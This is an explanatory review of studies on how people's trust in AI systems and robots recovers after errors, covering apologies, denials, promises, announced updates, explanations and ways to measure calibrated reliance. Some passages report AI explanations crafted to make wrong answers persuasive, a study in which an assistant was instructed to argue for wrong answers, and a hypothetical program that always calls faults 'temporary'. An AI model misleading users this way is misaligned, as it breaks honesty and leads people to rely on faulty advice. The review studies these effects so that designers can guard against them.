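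| | Rise in trust per round, no explanation | Rise in trust per round, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithm" | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| "AI" | 1.24 | 1.30 |

If two groups of people using the algorithm had equal trust after the error, these rates would put them about five points apart on the 100-point scale six rounds later. Candrian and Scherer argue that the explanation made the algorithm's error seem less permanent, and that it could help the AI less because people already saw the AI's errors as temporary. The figures fit this account, but this study did not measure how permanent the error seemed. Their theory also predicts that an explanation will help if it makes the cause seem external, uncontrollable or unstable, so any of these could have produced the benefit.

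Other researchers have tested more directly how people respond to an algorithm they believe can learn. Berger and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on an algorithm after becoming familiar with its errors, but that showing them it could learn offset this effect. In 2023, Reich, Kaju and Maglio reported seven preregistered studies in which people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Telling them that an algorithm could learn made them more willing to use it.

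The assumption that AI can't learn from its mistakes may also spread distrust to systems that had nothing to do with the error. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that people generalised from one AI's error to other AI systems more than they did from a comparable human error, seemingly because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn.

Watching a system improve gives people much more evidence that a particular weakness is going away than reading that it "can learn." The models behind AI assistants, for example, usually stay the same between updates, so correcting a mistake will not by itself make the model better the next day. A user who takes "self-learning" to mean that the error will soon disappear has mistaken a stable cause for a temporary one.

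### Announcing an update

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared an announced update with an apology, a denial, a promise and no message. Their 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified either shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others were shapes the researchers had invented or obscure animals, so participants could do little better than guess.

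The AI was right on eight of the first ten images, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Participants who received a message saw it just before the last ten. Each message acknowledged that the participant's trust had suffered and ended with the hope that they could trust the AI again. In between, it either expressed regret, rejected blame, promised to do better or announced that the AI's underlying model had changed. A six-second delay made the model update more believable.

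The table shows trust after the last ten images, relative to people who saw no message. The figures come from combining the differences that Pareek and colleagues published, which are adjusted for each person's earlier trust in the AI. The trust scale ran from 1 to 7.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

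Only the update did significantly better than silence, and it also did significantly better than the promise. Both messages gave people a reason to expect fewer errors, but the update described a change that had already happened rather than what the AI would do. Participants doubted that an AI could make promises. A believable account of how the fault was fixed may therefore matter more than an assurance that it will be fixed.

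To many people a new model suggests a better one, so the update conveyed more than how long the fault would last. Trust after the update rose above its original level, although the AI's accuracy was the same as at the start. An announcement that a temporary fault had passed would have given people a reason to return to their earlier trust but not to exceed it.

Participants also checked the AI's performance where they could. The odds that they accepted its answer about an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. One participant who saw no message wrote that after such mistakes "the AI has to re-earn my trust". Easy cases are a sensible check on a claimed repair only if the fault affected easy and hard cases alike, because an AI that recognises cats again may still confuse two rare birds.

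### Promises and repeated failures

Experiments have had mixed results on whether promises help. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation of its failure did. They also cite *Robot Broken Promise?*, by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, an online study of a robot that repeatedly failed by showing one thing while saying another. When that robot made a promise and failed again, trust fell further than when it said nothing about its failure. Both results could be true if a promise raises trust until the robot breaks it.

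The same test applies to a claim that a fault has passed, because the claim implies that the next use will go better. Suppose a warehouse robot drops a box and reports that the fault has cleared. The robot drops 40% of its boxes when it has the fault and 5% when it doesn't. A worker is 80% sure that the report comes from a proper check, in which case the report is right 95% of the time. Otherwise, the robot makes the same report after every drop, and the report is right half the time.

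On hearing the first report, she should put the chance that the fault is gone at 86%. If the robot then drops the next box, she should also become less confident in its reports. The table shows what happens if every report is followed by another drop, treating each report as a new attempt to clear the fault:

| Report that the fault has cleared | Confidence that reports come from a check | Chance that the fault is gone |
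|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 86% |
| Second | 55% | 75% |
| Third | 26% | 62% |
| Fourth | 10% | 54% |

By the fourth report, the same sentence is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. If the robot had stayed silent, the worker would have lost confidence in its grip but not in its reports, and she could still have believed it when it later announced a real repair. This may be why a broken promise reduces trust more than silence does.

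A true report that a fault has cleared can look false, because robots without the fault also drop boxes. If the robot drops a box straight after its first report, there is a 43% chance that the fault had cleared. If the robot promises to do better, the worker may count every later drop against it. If it reports that "the gripper's air pressure is back to normal", the claim is more specific and somebody can check it on a gauge.

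Repeated failures also seem to make other kinds of trust repair less effective. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. The robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised to be trustworthy, but none of these fully repaired trust after three mistakes. In their review of such work, Zhang and colleagues also report that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring a robot's perceived ability and integrity as its failures accumulate.

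The researchers worry that people will not give a robot another chance and will miss its benefits. That would be a loss if the robot had really improved, but otherwise full trust would have been misplaced. Webb and colleagues also point out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover from the last one. Researchers could let the robot perform well for a while after the third mistake to learn whether the repairs had stopped working or had too little time to work.

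Repeated errors do not always erode trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more over time, although it remained imperfect. They had learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them slightly, much as operators of the pasteurisation plant learned to work around a continuous fault, so their trust did not depend on a promise that the flaws would soon disappear.

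### Why apologies and denials give mixed results

Researchers usually classify trust repairs as apologies, denials, explanations or promises, but the messages they test often mix these. Participants in *Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) read about an AI teammate that had let its group down on a student project. In one version of its apology, the AI accepted responsibility, promised that the failure would not happen again and reaffirmed its commitment to the group. If such a message restores trust, the promise may be the reason.

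Harris tried to link these messages to stability by asking people how lasting the cause of the AI's behaviour seemed. Those who thought the cause was more lasting were much less likely to expect the AI to change (r = −0.69). This supports the idea that perceived permanence determines what people expect next, although it is a correlation between two rather similar questions.

Harris's dissertation is poor evidence that apologizing makes a fault seem temporary. Harris concluded that a denial made the AI's behaviour seem more lasting than an apology did, but the reported averages suggest the opposite (3.69 after a denial and 4.02 after an apology). If higher scores meant less lasting, the averages would support the conclusion, but the correlation would then contradict the theory unless the second scale was also reversed.

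The effect of an apology also depends on whether people attribute the fault to incompetence or dishonesty. *I don't believe you* (Sebo, 2019) gives the example of an accountant who files a tax return incorrectly, either because she does not know the relevant law or on purpose. If she apologizes for not knowing the law, she can still learn it and do better next year, but an apology for cheating confirms that she is willing to cheat. This fits research on trust between people, which has found that apologies work better after failures of competence and denials work better after failures of integrity. Webb and colleagues report that Sebo's experiment, in which a robot let people down in a competitive game, is consistent with the finding about competence.

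In a 2018 thesis, Quinn tested apologies and denials with an automated aid for dispatching taxis. Apologies repaired trust better after failures of competence than after failures of integrity, as they do between people. Denials, however, worked about equally well after both, which may be because few people believe that a dispatching program has integrity.

In Kox (2025), a human or robot partner explained a failure as either an error or a choice. Calling it an error repaired every measured aspect of the partner's trustworthiness, but calling it a choice repaired only perceived ability, not perceived goodwill or integrity. People responded to the robot and the human in the same way. One possible reason for the difference between the explanations is that an error may not happen again, while a partner would presumably repeat a deliberate choice in the same situation.

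Trust recovery also varies with the kind of technical failure. Zhang (2021) divided robots' failures into logic, semantic and syntax failures, and tested each with an apology that blamed the robot, an apology that blamed something else, a denial or no attempt to repair trust. Zhang and colleagues' review describes similar work in which logic failures often damaged trust the most and an apology that accepted blame was dependable across conditions. They also report that a denial can be worse than saying nothing.

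This seems to contradict Kim and Song, who found that trust fell less when the agent blamed something external. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* is consistent with the review. In that online study, 37 people found AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors if they accepted blame and apologised sincerely than if they blamed others. But people can like an agent for admitting a weakness and still expect the weakness to cause another error. When deciding whether to follow an agent's next stock tip, they may therefore prefer one whose mistake had an external cause. Who or what the agent blames may also matter, since blaming a colleague can seem less fair than blaming the market.

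In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a preregistered study, 162 people compared a chatbot's rote, empathic and explanatory apologies and generally preferred the explanatory ones. That is a reason to include an explanation, but it does not show how much people would rely on the chatbot afterwards.

Users' views of robots may also affect how well a repair works. In a study with 100 people, Esterwood and Robert (2022) found that a person's attitude toward robots mattered most when the repair was a promise. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a test with 400 people of whether repairs depend on how much of a mind people think a robot has. An apology may mean more to someone who believes that a robot can feel regret, and a promise to someone who believes that it can form intentions.

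In 2023, Pak and Rovira proposed a broader account based on the psychology of persuasion. In their account, people who are motivated and able to think about a message judge its content, while others respond to surface features such as a polite tone. A busy driver might find "Sorry, temporary fault" reassuring because it sounds polite, while a mechanic would ask what the fault was and how the car had detected that it was over. Experiments could therefore find that the better explanation is more effective when participants are attentive and that the nicer voice is more effective when they are distracted.

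Whether a denial is true must also affect how people receive it. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, people correctly judged the AI's answers about familiar shapes more than 99% of the time. They had watched it call a rectangle a triangle, so they knew it was at fault when it denied blame. A denial would be correct if the aid had been right and the user wrong. For example, a driver might think a navigation system has missed a turn when the road is in fact closed. Once she saw the barrier, she would have no error to hold against the system.

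## When an explanation raises trust too far

A message that a fault has cleared can restore trust whether or not it is true. If the fault is still there, the user goes back to an aid she had good reason to stop using.

### Telling repair from persuasion

Suppose researchers run an experiment in the sorting office. The program reads 95% of postcodes correctly when it is sound and 60% when it has a stable fault, while the clerks get 80% right by hand. After an error, one version of the program displays nothing, another always displays "temporary", and another displays the true cause. For illustration, assume that clerks follow the program on 60% of letters if they see no message, 90% if they see "temporary" and 10% if they see "lasting". Out of every 100 letters, they would then get this many right:

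| Message after the error | Program has recovered | Program is still faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 68 |
| Always "temporary" | 93.5 | 62 |
| The true cause | 93.5 | 78 |

If the program recovers for everyone, the honest version and the one that always displays "temporary" show clerks the same word, so researchers could not tell the two apart even with a perfect trust questionnaire. The versions differ only when the program stays faulty, and in that case always displaying "temporary" is worse than giving no explanation.

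Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that a better test would have researchers vary the system's trustworthiness themselves, give participants something to lose, and let them choose whether to rely on the system. In one design Miller describes, participants get to know a better and a worse system, then, before seeing either system's answer, choose which one will do the next task.

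Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose a similar test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that Lee and See call this responsiveness the resolution of trust, which is low if a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. To test a claim about how long an error will last, researchers should have people read the claim, then make the aid recover for some of them and stay faulty for others.

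*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when the quality of an AI's advice fell partway through a task, the share of good final moves dropped from 70% to 21%. The share recovered only to 33% over the next five trials, although people's unaided first choices had hardly changed.

Researchers also need to measure what people do, because trust questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between trust scores and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

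### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers can also test calibration without changing the aid's overall reliability, by comparing what people do when it is right with what they do when it is wrong. The clerk first types her own answer, then sees the program's, then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures for this procedure, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

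- Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the program was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps the right answer when she was right at first and the program was wrong.

An explanation that helps people judge an AI's advice should raise at least one of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance without lowering the other. One that merely persuades them will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported this pattern for explanations that included examples. These raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but people who saw them had between 1% and 25% lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

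A single score that combines cases where the aid is right with cases where it is wrong can hide this problem. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people follow five more of every hundred recommendations, whether right or wrong. They gain four right decisions and one wrong one, so their score improves even though they are no better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The authors warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

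Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, found limited consensus on how valid existing measures are across fields.

### What false reassurance costs

If the clerk is told that a stable fault is temporary and believes it, she follows a program that is right 60% of the time instead of working by hand, where she is right 80% of the time. She loses 20 correct decisions in every 100 letters until she notices. If she distrusts a program that has recovered, she is right 80% of the time instead of 95%, and loses 15 correct decisions in every 100. She should therefore follow the program as long as the chance of a stable fault is below 15/35, or about 43%.

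If higher stakes make every error equally worse, they change this threshold only when the effort of typing counts, because otherwise both losses grow together. If a misdirected letter is less than five times as much trouble as typing a code, the clerk should follow even a program she knows is faulty. As errors become more serious, the effort matters less and the threshold falls towards 43%.

It falls much further if the program's errors are worse than hers. A program might send a letter to the wrong country, for example, while her own slips only delay it by a day. Leaving out the effort of typing, and counting losses in units of one error by the clerk, the balance is:

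| Cost of a program error | Loss per 100 letters from trusting a faulty program | Loss per 100 letters from distrusting a sound one | She should stop if the chance of a stable fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Twice hers | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| Three times hers | 100 | 5 | 5% |

After an unexplained error, the chance of a stable fault was 30%, and a 90% accurate diagnosis of "transient" lowered it to 4.5%. If the program's errors are twice as bad as hers, going back to the program is justified only because of that diagnosis. If they are three times as bad, the diagnosis barely justifies going back, and a slightly less accurate one would not.

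The total loss also depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the clerk trusts the "transient" diagnosis as much as its accuracy warrants, learns at once whether each reading was right, and updates her estimate as before. If all errors are equally bad, she will stop following a faulty program after six or seven letters on average, having lost one or two. If nobody tells her which readings were wrong, she could follow it all day and lose 200 in 1,000. Needless distrust can last just as long if she stops looking at the program's readings.

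In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In an experiment without feedback, it persuaded students in the fifth conversation 90% of the time if it had been right before and 89% of the time if it had been wrong.

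In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback and made the last question one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it. These are the shares of students it persuaded:

| | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

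Only the difference in the top row was significant. Feedback helped students learn to resist a bad assistant, but it also made those with a good one more vulnerable when it was eventually wrong. Unlike an ordinary aid, the assistant was trying to persuade them, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use.

Feedback did not tell students why the assistant was wrong either. In the first experiment, students whose assistant had always been wrong thought its errors were about as likely to be unintentional (5.7 out of 7) as to result from somebody instructing it to mislead them (5.9). Similarly, a clerk with perfect feedback would learn that the program was failing, but not whether to wait or call an engineer.

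### Explanations of wrong answers

Three studies from 2026 examined whether explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. The clearest evidence comes from Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job, using each applicant's CV and a score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much grades, experience and other qualifications had raised or lowered each score.

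The charts shown with the low scores were wrong too. One counted English skills against an applicant whose CV said they were fluent. The researchers expected the faulty charts to expose the error, but people with charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people without them. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

People noticed that something was wrong, since they found the inaccurate scores more unexpected than the accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74 out of 5) and trusted the system less after seeing them. The charts made people feel that they understood the system better, but did not make the errors more surprising and barely changed trust ratings. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore not have revealed the harm. Hunsicker and colleagues had not planned this analysis as their main test, so another experiment should confirm it.

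Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), counted how often people switched to an AI's right and wrong answers. The 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their minds. The AI was right half the time, and 102 of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced its verdict. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one about 0.6 times.

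The researchers concluded that explanations have competing effects. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to adopt its errors, after controlling for their other beliefs. But they also thought it was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with adopting more errors. Overall, people who found it more transparent made more switches of both kinds, and the two increases were about the same size.

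This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI. Someone who already likes AI might find it transparent, think it competent and follow its advice, whatever the explanation contains. The correlation between receiving an explanation and adopting the AI's errors was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200 (p ≈ .14).

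*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. Each of 205 people saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. People gave the explanation as the reason for their trust rating about 65% of the time. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones.

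Those averages leave out many of the people who caught the error, because someone who knew the answer would tend to give prior knowledge as the reason for their rating. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 and 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business, but were better at telling right and wrong answers apart in mathematics and law.

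Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on explanations could not tell good from bad. Their study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations raised trust in wrong answers. The most convincing explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone. A failure message that gives a precise figure and a technical cause has the same style, and few users could check the figure or the cause.

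None of these studies tested explanations of a failure or of how long it would last. The AI gave reasons for its answer without acknowledging any error. The closest evidence is still the 2003 finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that knowing why an aid might err raised trust in it, even when the aid did not deserve it. AI assistants may add to the risk because their explanations of their own errors can be fluent but wrong.

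### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people may skip both and follow the AI. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier.

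Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often.

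The form of the explanation mattered too. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so higher stakes alone may encourage some checking.

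This account fits the result from Hunsicker and colleagues, where people could use the charts to find an error only by comparing them with the CV, which was much of the work of assessing the applicant. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a route that stays within the walls proves that the exit is right, and few explanations prove anything so quickly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, provides some support from a less artificial task. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

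Reassurance may also stop people from checking the evidence, by removing the distrust that leads them to check it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Some claims about an error's duration are easy to check. A car that reports its camera is clear could show the driver the camera's picture once she has parked, so she can see whether mud is still on the lens. A claim that a loose connection has stopped failing is harder to check, because one good picture proves little. To judge it, she needs to know how often similar claims have been true.

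### Safeguards for the word "temporary"

A system can make its "temporary" verdicts more credible by checking whether they were right. The designer first has to define a correct verdict, such as one followed by a normal error rate over the next hundred readings. The clerk's program would make about 5 errors in those readings if it had recovered and about 40 if it had not, so the test would rarely give the wrong result. The message could then include the record: "Of the last 200 faults reported as temporary, 191 had cleared." She would see that rate with the 90% accurate diagnosis. A short record deserves less confidence, since nine right out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

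This record can look excellent even when the system misses most lasting faults. Software developers, for example, call an automated test "flaky" if it sometimes fails when nothing is wrong with the program, and they often ignore such tests. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) reports that, in Google's Chromium browser project, existing methods labelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. An average build had about 250 flaky tests, and each failing build had about one test that revealed a real fault. With those proportions, a method that missed three-quarters of the real faults but labelled every flaky failure correctly would still be right 99.7% of the time when it called a failure flaky.

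Designers should therefore also track how many lasting faults the system first called temporary. A message that always reads "temporary" would mislabel all of them. Past failures can also help the system classify new ones. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study in which rerunning tests confirmed only 23% of flaky failures. It also finds that flaky failures tend to repeat, so a new one often matches an old one.

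The system should also announce when an error comes back. After a "transient" diagnosis, the clerk faces a 4.5% chance that the fault is stable. One more error soon afterwards raises it to 28%, and a second raises it to 75%. If the program's errors are as harmful as hers, she should stop following it at the second repeat, and if they are twice as harmful, at the first. A new "transient" diagnosis from the same check should lower her estimate only slightly, because whatever made the check wrong the first time may have made it wrong again.

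Other researchers have proposed ways to make people more critical of explanations in general. Fan and colleagues suggest checking every figure and citation and marking each as verified or unverified. Matschak and colleagues suggest having users record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation. Neither group tested its proposal. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which making people think before accepting advice reduced their reliance on wrong predictions but also on right ones, a trade-off that might be more acceptable in a car than in a sorting office.

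When a claim fails, the system should withdraw it explicitly, since a driver who sees only a new message may treat the second drift as a separate event and go on believing the explanation for the first. For the car with the lane-keeping aid, the correction could read:

> The message about the 14:02 drift was wrong. It gave spray as the cause, but the camera lost its signal again at 15:10 in dry weather. Lane keeping is off until a garage has checked the camera's wiring.

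The manufacturer should send a correction to everyone who received the same mistaken diagnosis, including drivers whose cars have not drifted again, because those drivers are the most likely to still believe it.
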